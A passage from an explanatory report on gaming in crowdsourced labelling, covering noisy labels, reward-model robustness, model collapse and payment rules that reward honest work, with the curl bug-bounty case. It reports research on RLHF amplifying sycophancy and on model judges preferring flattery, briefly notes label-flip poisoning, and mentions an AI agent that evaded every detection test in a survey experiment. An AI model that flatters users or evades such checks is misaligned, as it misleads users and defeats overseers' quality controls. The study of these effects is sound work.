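The adjustment helped most with preferences, where ordinary correlated agreement sometimes did worse than chance. For the other judgements, the average gain was only 0.01 or 0.02. The Dawid–Skene method often did better when all the cheats were guessing or favouring one answer, and it also works well when there are few copiers or each uses a different model. In most cases, the adjustment beat ordinary correlated agreement even when a model labelled only half of the questions, which limits the cost of labelling.

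These experiments tested detection, since nobody was paid according to the score. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, so a requester who withheld pay for low scores would penalise honest people. The five models are now old, and newer ones may imitate human judgements more closely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks where people remain the standard. If models become much more accurate than people, what remains after the adjustment may be mostly shared human error, and the requester would be paying for that.

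Other researchers have applied peer prediction to the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a language model predicts a second model's answer to a question, with and without seeing a third model's answer. The third model's score depends on how much its answer raises the log-probability of the second model's actual answer. If that probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. Developers can use such scores to evaluate and train models rather than to set pay. Mistakes that the models share because of similar training data could raise the score, just as a shared irrelevant feature could.

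## What each kind of gaming does to the training signal

No payment rule stops every gamed answer, so some reach the training data. Random answers dilute the training signal, and fixed-pattern answers bias it. Answers pasted from a language model may be mostly correct, but they make the data less varied and pass that model's tendencies on to the model trained on them.

### One vote under three kinds of gaming

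Suppose five workers, picked at random from a large pool, vote on whether each picture shows an owl. If all five are honest, with the same 85 percent accuracy and independent errors as before, the majority vote is right 97 percent of the time.

If 30 percent of answers are random, a single answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.745, and the vote is right 89 percent of the time. If that 30 percent are all "yes" instead, a single answer is right with probability 0.895 when there is an owl and 0.595 when there isn't. The vote is then right on 99 percent of the owl pictures but only 67 percent of the others.

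| Answers | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% random | 89% | 99.6% |
| 50% random | 80% | 97% |
| 30% always "yes", owl pictures | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% always "yes", other pictures | 67% | 83% |
| 50% always "yes", owl pictures | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% always "yes", other pictures | 36% | 22% |

Random clicking does not make a large majority vote settle on the wrong answer. If a share *s* of answers is random, each answer is right with probability 0.5 + 0.35(1 − *s*), which stays above one half as long as anyone is honest. Random clicking mainly raises the requester's costs. To get back to 97 percent accuracy, the requester needs 13 votes per picture instead of five when 30 percent of answers are random, and roughly 750 when 90 percent are.

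If a share *s* of answers is fixed at "yes", an answer on a picture without an owl is right with probability 0.85(1 − *s*). Once *s* exceeds 41 percent, that probability drops below one half, so the majority vote on these pictures is more likely to be wrong than right, and buying more votes makes it worse. The requester may not notice if most pictures show owls. When nine in ten do, a vote of five with half the answers fixed at "yes" is still right 93 percent of the time overall.

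The answers still contain useful information, though. When half of them are fixed at "yes", pictures without an owl get about 58 percent "yes" answers and owl pictures get about 93 percent. A requester who knew this could collect many votes per picture and label it an owl only if more than 75 percent were "yes". The Dawid–Skene method does something similar by estimating how each worker tends to answer.

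Now suppose that 30 percent of answers are copies from one language model, which is right 95 percent of the time and makes its errors independently of people. The vote is still right 97 percent of the time overall, but only 67 percent of the time on the one picture in 20 that the model gets wrong. These pictures account for almost two thirds of the vote's mistakes. Once copies exceed 41 percent of answers, the vote usually repeats the model's mistakes. A new model trained on these labels then learns the old model's errors, which the requester can't easily detect from overall accuracy.

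### The theory of noisy labels

The same distinction between random and one-sided errors matters in training. A model learns by reducing a penalty, called the loss, for disagreeing with the labels. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a learning method noise-tolerant if it is as accurate on correct labels after training on noisy labels as after training on clean ones. They showed that a loss that counts errors is very noise-tolerant but hard to minimise in practice. Squared error tolerates only uniform noise, where every label is equally likely to be wrong.

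In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues found a way to correct any loss for noise that depends only on the true answer, according to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). Let *a* be the probability that an owl picture gets the label "no", and *b* the probability that a picture without an owl gets the label "yes". For a picture labelled "yes", the corrected loss is

[(1 − *b*) × (loss for "yes") − *a* × (loss for "no")] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

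For a picture labelled "no", *a* and *b* swap places, and so do the two losses. The result, averaged over the noise, equals the loss on the true label if *a* + *b* is less than 1.

If the requester trains on single answers and 30 percent are random, *a* and *b* are both 0.255. If 30 percent are always "yes", *a* is 0.105 and *b* is 0.405. The sum is 0.51 in both cases, which is less than 1, so a requester who knows the two rates can correct for either kind of gaming. The correction divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, or 0.49, which magnifies chance variation, so it needs more data. It doesn't work for answers copied from a language model, because the model's mistakes depend on the picture and not just on whether it shows an owl.

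*Label Noise* (2024) proves that training without correcting for label noise is nearly as good as any method can be in the worst case, under conditions that limit how far the noise weakens the signal. Random clicking can meet these conditions more easily than colluders who form a majority. But Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that even uniform noise can reduce some common methods to guessing.

### Random noise in preference data

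Early results suggested that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs and found no effect on performance until 30 to 40 percent of pairs were wrong. A random clicker picks the wrong answer half the time, so this corresponds to 60 to 80 percent random clicking. On one dataset, swapping 30 percent of labels also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, probably by making an overconfident model less confident.

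However, accuracy is an incomplete test because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A, the usual scoring rule gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. If 30 percent of clicks are random, A's share drops to 57 percent and its lead to 0.28. Accuracy is unchanged because A is still ahead, but the signal is weaker.

Wu (2026) measured both in *Aligning to Illusions* by training two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Wu randomly swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. The average lead halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Those error rates are equivalent to about 33 and 65 percent of labels coming from random clicking.

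With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy but changed its choice on 11 percent of the test pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. The noise also made the model rely more on superficial features such as answer length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped.

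Wu then tested the effect on the answers a user would see. A chatbot generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with the model trained on the original labels. Selection improved the answers less as the noise grew, and not at all at 50 percent noise, where the labels were random. Even then, the noisy model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

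No person judged the final answers in this test, and the original labels were an unreliable standard. When Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to judge HH-RLHF pairs, they agreed with the original labels only 56.1 percent of the time.

A larger model also held up well against moderate noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings of how much better one answer was than another, some of which they had replaced with random ones. The table shows its scores on two standard tests of reward models, where random guessing would score 0.5.

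| Random ratings | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

When half the ratings were random, the RewardBench score fell from 0.728 to 0.636 on difficult chat questions but only from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety. Small differences may be due to chance, since the reasoning score was higher with 75 percent random ratings (0.724) than with 50 percent (0.619).

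Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved ratings one step up or down the scale, and found little effect. But each rating was equally likely to move either way, so the errors largely cancelled out. The result is therefore weak evidence about workers who all rate too high or all rate too low.

More data can make up for random noise, as it does in voting. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, but performance still followed the same trend as the number of comparisons grew. The researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to become clear.

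Wrong labels do more harm on close calls than on clear ones. When Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, the smaller model changed 23 percent of its choices if the swapped pairs were those with the clearest difference, and 40 percent if they were those with the smallest. Workers who skim probably make the more harmful errors, because they can spot an obvious difference at a glance but not a subtle one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore treats the chance of a wrong label as depending on the pair.

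Nobody knows how much noise real preference data contain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4 and 47.8 percent of the labels, depending on the dataset, and 39 percent in HH-RLHF. Some flagged labels may be sincere minority opinions, and the detector can't identify gaming. But *RLTHF* (2025) provides some evidence that many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. It reversed the 25 percent that a model disagreed with, and a chatbot trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original.

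Pan and colleagues also tested how label noise affects chatbot behaviour. They reversed some labels in a safety dataset, trained reward models on it, and used those models to train two chatbots. Their method for leaving out suspicious labels raised one chatbot's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. They didn't report scores for chatbots trained with the unaltered labels, so we can't tell how much damage the noise did in total.

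### Preferences that lean one way

In preference tasks, a worker who always picks the answer on the left does no more harm than a random clicker if the software shuffles the sides. Shuffling doesn't help against workers who always pick the longer answer. If 30 percent of judgments follow that rule and the rest are honest, a majority vote of five is right on 99 percent of pairs where the longer answer is better, but only 67 percent of pairs where the shorter one is. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, which trains the chatbot to write longer answers.

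Training can turn a small bias into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. An idealised form of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*β* × score), where *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60 percent of the time. If all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get another, agreeing answers score 0.41 points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^*β*, where *β* sets how strongly training favors higher scores. At *β* = 5, the chatbot agrees 65 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the ratings were random, it would agree only 51 percent of the time, because random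 ratings weaken the effect of raters' preferences, whether those preferences are good or bad.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

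Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began. This is compatible with the finding that preference training amplifies sycophancy, since training can amplify a habit only if the model already has it. Together, the findings suggest that cleaner preference data alone won't eliminate sycophancy.

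Reward models can also exaggerate a mild preference in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training examples. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen the structured one 65.5 percent of the time. On new pairs that differed mainly in structure, reward models chose the structured one 89.5 percent of the time. People liked structure on the new pairs too, so the gap between those figures overstates the models' error. Jargon is a clearer case. In the training examples, people had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4 percent of the time, yet on the new pairs reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

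These biases may come from sincere tastes, and none of the experiments added colluding workers. A colluding group that always favoured one kind of answer should have the same effect, because the training program receives only the labels. Fatigue could also have this effect if tired raters' labels all shift in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes in raters systematically distort labels and affect later training.

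One-sided errors are also harder to clean up. Pan and colleagues' method assumes that good labels are more consistent with similar examples than bad ones are, and they acknowledge that this can fail when the noise has its own pattern. Deliberate poisoning can be more efficient than any of this gaming because an attacker can choose to flip the few labels that will do the most damage, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes.

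### Lost variety and model collapse

Answers pasted from a language model can distort preference data even if the model always picks the more popular answer. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, but the model always picks A. If 30 percent of workers copy the model, A's share of the votes rises to 72 percent, and its lead in the reward model grows from 0.41 to 0.94 points. B's share falls from 40 to 28 percent, a loss of almost a third.

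Written answers also lose variety. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that language models' survey answers are less diverse and more positive than people's. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice, so grammar help may not be harmless. They also asked researchers how such text affects their work. Of the 127 who answered, 24 said it made the data more uniform, 12 worried about training future models on it, and two thought crowdsourced data were already so poor that it made little difference.

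The requester's own process can have a similar effect. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from writing labels to checking a model's suggestions, and note that workers tend to confirm suggestions that look plausible. They warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from data validated by their own earlier versions.

In the extreme case, the loop leads to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more and more AI-generated data. Suppose a model learns the average length of people's complaints from 100 examples, with a typical error of one word. It then writes 100 complaints, the next model learns only from those, and so on. Each generation adds its own error, so the typical error after 25 generations is five words. The lengths also vary less, losing about 22 percent of their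 variance over the same 25 generations if each model estimates the spread in a standard way.

If each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original 100 complaints, the typical error never exceeds 1.3 words. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves a similar result for linear models, where squared error grows steadily when new data replace the old but stays below a fixed limit when data accumulate. These results are the main objection to predictions of collapse, since developers rarely throw away all their human data.

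*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but some models collapse anyway.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, accepts that the share of real data is a valid concern but rejects the idea that collapse is inevitable unless that share stays above zero. Error can stay within a limit but stop falling. In the complaints example, 25 batches from real people would reduce the typical error to 0.2 words, while accumulating the models' own output leaves it at about 1.3. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that accumulation alone can't improve performance from one generation to the next.

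Crowdsourcing is one source of the fresh human data developers use to prevent this. When workers paste in a chatbot's answers, the developer unknowingly adds more synthetic data instead. The scale of the problem is uncertain. Collapse experiments typically feed models their own output directly, not through paid workers, and Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT's help in only 1 percent of Prolific submissions. At that rate, full collapse is a remote risk for preference data. Lost variety is a more realistic concern on platforms where many workers paste chatbot answers.

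### Damage to evaluation and research

Companies also use crowdsourced answers to test models. If half the pictures show owls and 30 percent of answers are random, a perfect model scores only 89 percent against labels decided by a vote of five workers. If that 30 percent are all "yes" instead, it scores 83 percent. A model that has learned the workers' bias may score higher than a model that is always right.

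Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges preferred flattering answers 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, that went unnoticed until months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

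In research, random answers make real effects harder to detect. If 30 percent of participants answer at random, the difference between two experimental groups shrinks to 70 percent of its true size. If the spread of answers stays the same, a study large enough to detect the original effect 80 percent of the time now detects it only about half the time. Getting back to 80 percent requires about twice as many participants. Wang and colleagues, who found many puppet accounts in their own studies, suggest that puppets may have caused false null results in other studies and that some unpublished work may be worth revisiting. They also think many earlier studies, especially those with robust designs, probably remain valid.

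Puppet accounts can also create false positives. If everyone in a poll answers twice under different names, the sample looks twice as large as it is, and a statistical test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gives one about 17 percent of the time.

Fixed answers are especially misleading when researchers study something rare. If 2 percent of honest participants have had an unusual illness and 5 percent of all participants click "yes" to everything, the measured rate is 6.9 percent. These 5 percent also say "yes" to every other rare condition on the list, so unrelated illnesses appear to go together. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to consider both random and systematic errors in their analysis, since ignoring them can make real relationships look weaker and bias estimates.

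## Setting checks and rewards so that honest work pays best

To correct gamed data afterwards, a requester must know roughly how much gaming the data contain and of what kind. The alternative is to make honest work pay better than cheating from the start. Most of the principles below change one of three terms in the earlier incentive condition: how often the requester catches a cheater, what the cheater then loses, and how much effort cheating saves.

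### Pair the chance of being caught with something to lose

Crowdsourcing platforms let requesters pay workers but not fine them, as Shah and Zhou note in *Double or Nothing* (2014). A worker who cheats can therefore lose only unpaid earnings and access to future work.

The earlier batch of 100 tasks paid $5 and took $4 worth of honest effort. If the worker's account is worthless and audits are always accurate, the requester has to audit more than 80 percent of such batches to deter cheating. The requester can cut this to one in ten by holding back pay until the worker has finished ten batches, having an expert inspect one at random, and paying either the full $50 or nothing. Faking one batch saves $4 of effort but brings a one in ten chance of losing $50, an average loss of $5. Each further fake batch adds the same $4 saving and the same $5 loss, so honest work always pays better.

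Holding back pay makes workers wait longer for their money and makes auditing mistakes hurt more. If auditors wrongly fail 5 percent of honest batches, an honest worker loses an average of $2.50 per ten batches whether the requester audits every batch or just one. But when pay is held back, the worker loses $50 at once from a single mistake.

Workers may also doubt that a promised bonus will be paid. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs that showed between one and 14 faces. They scored each photo from 0 to 100 by how closely the boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Workers on ordinary fixed pay averaged 73.7. Another group, who could earn about as much per face but got only 4 cents per photo up front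 and the rest as a later bonus, averaged 59.5. The researchers think workers were unwilling to do extra work for a promised bonus, even though the requester's account had a 99 percent approval rate.

The threat of losing future work did better. In the same study, the researchers gave two groups regular feedback on check questions. They warned one group that poor results would shut them out of later tasks, and offered the other a bonus on top of normal pay. The warned group averaged 75.5 and the bonus group 74.7, a difference that could easily be chance. A warning is free, unlike a bonus, but the researchers didn't block anyone in the warned group, and workers who discover that a threat is empty will probably ignore it. The threat also doesn't deter someone with a spare account.

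### Reward answers that a guesser cannot give

Paying for each correct answer rewards guessing, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Shah and Zhou's alternative lets workers skip questions and multiplies the bonus instead of adding to it. In their example, the requester hides three check questions in a task and the bonus starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to these questions doubles the bonus, which reaches 80 cents if all three are right. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer cancels it.

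Answering multiplies a worker's average bonus by 2*p*, where *p* is the probability of being right, so it pays more than skipping only if *p* is above one half. That threshold is too low for yes/no questions, where a pure guess is right half the time and so leaves the average bonus unchanged. A requester who wants answers only from workers who are at least 75 percent sure can multiply the bonus by 1/0.75, or 4/3, for each correct answer. A guess then reduces the average bonus by a third.

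Cancelling everything for one mistake looks arbitrary, but Shah and Zhou prove that it follows from two modest requirements. One is that workers do best by answering when their confidence is above a chosen threshold *T* and skipping when it is below. The other is the "no-free-lunch" axiom: a worker who gets every attempted check question wrong earns no bonus. The proof works like this:

1. At a confidence of exactly *T*, answering and skipping must pay the same on average. So *T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped), whatever the worker did on the other questions.
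2. A worker who gets one check question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing, by the axiom. If that worker answers one of the skipped questions instead, the two possible payments must average zero, by step 1. Pay can't be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this for every skipped question shows that one wrong answer always cancels the bonus.
3. Step 1 then reduces to *T* × (pay if right) = (pay if skipped), so each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*.

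*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) adapts the axiom to tasks where workers may select several options, and again only one rule satisfies it.

The table compares this rule with an additive one, which pays 8 cents for each right answer, 6 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The additive rule also encourages workers to skip when they are less than 75 percent sure. Both rules use ten check questions and cap the bonus at 80 cents.

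| What the worker does | Average bonus, adding | Average bonus, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, answers everything and is right 85% of the time | 68 cents | 15.7 cents |
| Guesses between two options | 40 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Skips everything | 60 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Always answers "no" when 90% of the checks are "no" | 72 cents | 27.9 cents |
| Pastes in answers from a model that is right 95% of the time | 76 cents | 47.9 cents |

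Multiplying leaves random guessers with almost nothing, and Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule with the same confidence threshold and maximum bonus pays them less. But the last two kinds of worker still earn more than the honest one.

Honest workers who answer everything do badly under this rule. The one in the table loses the whole bonus 80 percent of the time. Skipping helps workers a lot if they know which answers they are unsure of. Someone who is 99 percent sure on seven pictures in ten and close to guessing on the other three is also right about 85 percent of the time overall. If that worker skips the doubtful pictures, they earn 34 cents on average and lose the bonus only 7 percent of the time. The requester also learns which pictures are hard.

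Shah and Zhou's model takes a worker's confidence as given and ignores the effort of looking at the pictures. If looking at 100 pictures takes $4 worth of effort, the honest worker in the table has to earn $4 more than someone who skips everything, which requires a maximum bonus of about $28.50. Honest workers then average $5.60, and people who skip everything get $1.60. The requester can't reduce that $1.60 to zero, because by step 3 every right answer would also pay nothing.

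Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks involving images, text and speech. For each task, they hired 35 workers under each of three pay rules: fixed pay per correct answer, the skipping rule, and a version with several levels of confidence. Under the two new rules, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for similar or lower total pay. In five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were also more accurate in most cases, often with at most half as many errors.

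The experiment changed the payment and added a skip option at the same time, so the skip option alone may account for much of the gain. It also didn't test gaming. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that workers who spend a few minutes on a task for a few cents won't fully understand the payment rule, and that strategies for beating it would appear only after a platform adopted it. They expect the theory to prevent such gaming, but it assumes that workers don't know which questions are checks. A worker who recognises the checks can answer them, skip the rest and collect the full bonus.

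### Keep check questions fresh and balanced

Under the multiplying rule, balancing the checks as described earlier leaves the worker who always answers "no" with nothing.

Keeping the check questions fresh is more expensive. If each worker sees ten check questions from a pool of 100, twenty workers who compare notes have together seen about 88 percent of the pool. A newcomer who has their notes and guesses between two options on the rest will get at least seven out of ten right, enough to pass, more than 99 percent of the time. Workers can also spot the checks by how often they recur, since an ordinary picture goes to three or five workers and each check goes to one worker in ten. Checco and colleagues built a system that detects likely check questions in a similar way, and report that it still works against various forms of random ordering and against checks generated by a program.

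The requester needs about 900 check questions, instead of 100, to keep the same twenty workers from seeing more than a fifth of the pool between them. The requester could retire each check after five uses so that checks recur no more often than ordinary pictures. For 1,000 workers with ten checks each, that takes 2,000 trusted answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that the number of checks should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A worker who gives 100 answers would get ten checks and one who gives 10,000 would get 100, so checks take up a smaller share of long-serving workers' time.

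Workers can also learn from checks. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested visible checks with workers who drew boxes around faces in photos. These checks look like ordinary tasks until the worker submits an answer, then show the correct boxes, any missed faces and a score. With a check for about one photo in five, the average score rose from 73.7 to 75.5. The researchers also tried changing how they paid, splitting photos into smaller jobs and letting workers build on one another's boxes, but only visible checks produced better results than ordinary pay.

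An improved version reached 79.3. It put most of the checks near the start, at photos 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, and later checked one photo in 20. Workers could see their running score and earn bonuses for a high one. Anyone who failed a check got another next, and three failures in a row could end the job for workers whose average was too low. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes mattered. Some of the gain may also have come from weaker workers leaving or being shut out.

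Checks seem to work best when they continue throughout the job. Quality held steady when workers were checked regularly, but fell as they did more photos when they were checked only at the start or not at all.

All of these workers had already qualified for this kind of task, so the study is better evidence about helping willing workers than about stopping cheats. Visible checks are easier to leak, because workers learn which photos were checks. A requester can use one set of visible checks for teaching and a separate hidden set for deciding who gets paid. Visible checks also let workers object when the answer key is wrong.

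### Keep answers independent and use several measures

Random assignment and hidden answers protect the independence that voting relies on. In the face study, one group could see and adjust the boxes earlier workers had drawn. Each worker got 8 cents to add up to three boxes, fix existing ones or mark the photo as finished. This group averaged 55.6, the worst score of any group. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that some workers mistook the job for a simple check and marked photos as finished too soon. Marking a photo as finished was also the quickest way to earn the 8 cents.

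The task and the pay also differed from those of the other groups, which could have affected the result. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which building on other people's answers improved writing, brainstorming and translation. Requesters who hide answers lose that benefit, though the loss matters less for labeling birds than for writing essays.

Basing pay on several measures makes it harder to get paid without doing the work. Suppose a requester uses three measures, such as hidden checks, a peer prediction score and signs of pasting. Each catches half of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest workers, and their errors are independent. Flagging anyone who fails at least one measure catches 88 percent of cheats but also flags 14 percent of honest workers. The difference between the two rates, *D* − *f*, rises from 0.45 with one measure to 0.73 with three. Flagging only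 people who fail two or more cuts wrongful flags to below 1 percent but catches only half of cheats. One compromise is to have a person review anyone who fails at least one measure, and to withhold pay only after the review.

*A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) models workers who report the quality of their own work. The requester sets pay and the number of tasks based on everyone's reports, so that workers can't profit by lying or by secretly handing work to someone less able. More workers have more opportunities to collude, and preventing this may cost the requester so much that the extra workers aren't worth having. Li and colleagues support this with theory and simulations, not with real workers. They also assume that each worker's quality is fixed, so their rule doesn't address people who could do good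 work but don't bother.

### Make honest work nearly as cheap as faking it

In the 100-task batch, if a believable fake answer takes 3 cents of effort and an honest one takes 4, cheating saves only $1. Honest work then pays better once *D* − *f* exceeds 0.20, compared with 0.80 when faking takes no effort. Requesters can make honest work easier with clear instructions, worked examples and a "not sure" button, and they can make faking harder with questions that people can answer only by looking at the material.

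The redesigned Wikipedia task asked workers for counts and keywords. A language model can now produce those keywords in seconds, so a requester who uses this method today needs questions that are awkward to paste into a chatbot.

Redesigning a task can also backfire. Hettiachchi and colleagues split each photo into jobs of up to three faces to make crowded photos less tedious for workers. Workers took about three times as long per photo, and the average score was 67.5 or 71.7, depending on how the researchers had first located the faces, compared with 73.7 for ordinary whole-photo jobs.

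### Make reviewers live with their ratings

A platform's ratings are reliable only to the extent that reviewers have reason to be accurate. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) reports that most requesters and workers had high ratings, even though requesters complained of bad work and workers complained of unfair rejections. It attributes the high ratings to social pressure not to give negative feedback. A requester who approves bad work avoids an argument but harms other requesters.

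The Boomerang rating system makes ratings affect the people who give them. Workers whom a requester rates highly get first access to that requester's next tasks, so a requester who gives five stars to someone who clicked at random will probably get that person again. Similarly, workers see tasks from the requesters they rated highly at the top of their list. In field experiments, both sides gave ratings that were closer to their private opinions.

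The incentive is weak for a requester who never plans to post another task, which includes many researchers running a single survey. It also does little for a requester who hasn't read the answers and so has no private opinion to report. If trusted workers always get first choice, newcomers may find little left to do.

Companies that employ reviewers can apply the same idea by having a second person recheck a random sample of approvals. Otherwise, a reviewer paid by the item can approve everything without reading it, much as a worker can click answers at random.

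### Charge for entry where submitting is free and checking is expensive

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs inside phones, cars and televisions. Until the end of January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, meaning that it paid people who reported security flaws. It paid only for confirmed flaws, so a false report earned nothing. But submitting one was nearly free, and somebody at curl still had to investigate it.

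Curl had received 32 reports in 2025 by May, of which two were genuine and six were obvious AI junk, according to *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, a newsletter by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The project therefore investigated 16 reports for each real flaw. Stenberg argued that the underlying problem was how little effort it took to submit a report compared with dismissing one, rather than AI itself.

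Before ending its bug bounty, the curl project tried milder remedies that failed, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

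Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests that everyone who submits a report put down a deposit of, say, $100, and get it back if the report was at all earnest, even if it was mistaken. Suppose the reward is $500, a junk report has a one in 100 chance of success, and generating it takes $1 worth of effort. Without a deposit, the report makes an average profit of $4. Losing a deposit of just over $4 on each failure would wipe that out, so at these odds a deposit much smaller than $100 would be enough, and it would exclude fewer honest people.

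curl had considered an entry fee and decided against it. International payments and disputed charges would have created more work, and a fee might have put off people with real flaws to report.

The project dropped the reward instead, and briefly moved its reports to another platform. Reports fell sharply in the following weeks, though the move may have contributed to the drop. On March 1 curl returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without a reward (*curl security moves again*, 2026). In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed flaws, about the same as in 2024.

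This apparent success may owe more to better tools than to removing the incentive. Asked what had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI models had started to find real flaws. In the same post, he put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025, so ending the reward did not solve the volume problem. Other organisations saw similar growth. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a significant rise in submissions across the industry and says that AI and other new tools have made it easier to start in security research.

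curl received about ten new reports a day during one busy week in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had all involved AI and were typically accurate. Few of the people who sent them were gaming anything, but somebody still had to check the reports.

curl now charges for entry in ways other than money. It allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to spend a few extra minutes explaining the problem briefly in their own words. Since October 26, people have had to report less serious flaws in public, where others can help to assess them. This covers most of the work, because more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity, according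 to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too, before a fix is ready.

A cap like curl's would also suit labelling platforms. If a new account can do only 20 tasks at 5 cents each before someone reviews the work, a cheat can take at most $1 per account by then. If a replacement account costs $2, the cheat loses money. Honest newcomers keep all their pay and lose only the time they spend waiting for the review.

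### When every published rule becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to these rules too. Requesters can respond by keeping things secret, choosing at random what to check, or judging how useful the work turns out to be.

Keeping checks secret can delay gaming but not prevent it, because check questions leak, as the twenty workers with shared notes illustrate. In the October 2026 survey experiment, the one AI agent that escaped every test had a designer who knew the tests. Secrecy also hurts honest workers, who can't contest an accusation if nobody will tell them what it is. Hiding which items are checks is more defensible than hiding the rule itself. Under Shah and Zhou's payment rule, the requester explains the rule fully to workers but doesn't tell them which questions count.

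Random audits are harder to game than a fixed pool of check questions, especially if the requester chooses what to check after the worker has submitted everything, because then there is no list of questions to leak. Even workers who know the exact audit rate do best by working honestly, provided they have enough to lose. But an expert has to answer every audited item afresh. With 1,000 workers and ten audited items each, that means up to 10,000 expert answers, compared with 100 for a fixed pool. Random audits also don't stop a bot that is as accurate as the people it replaces.

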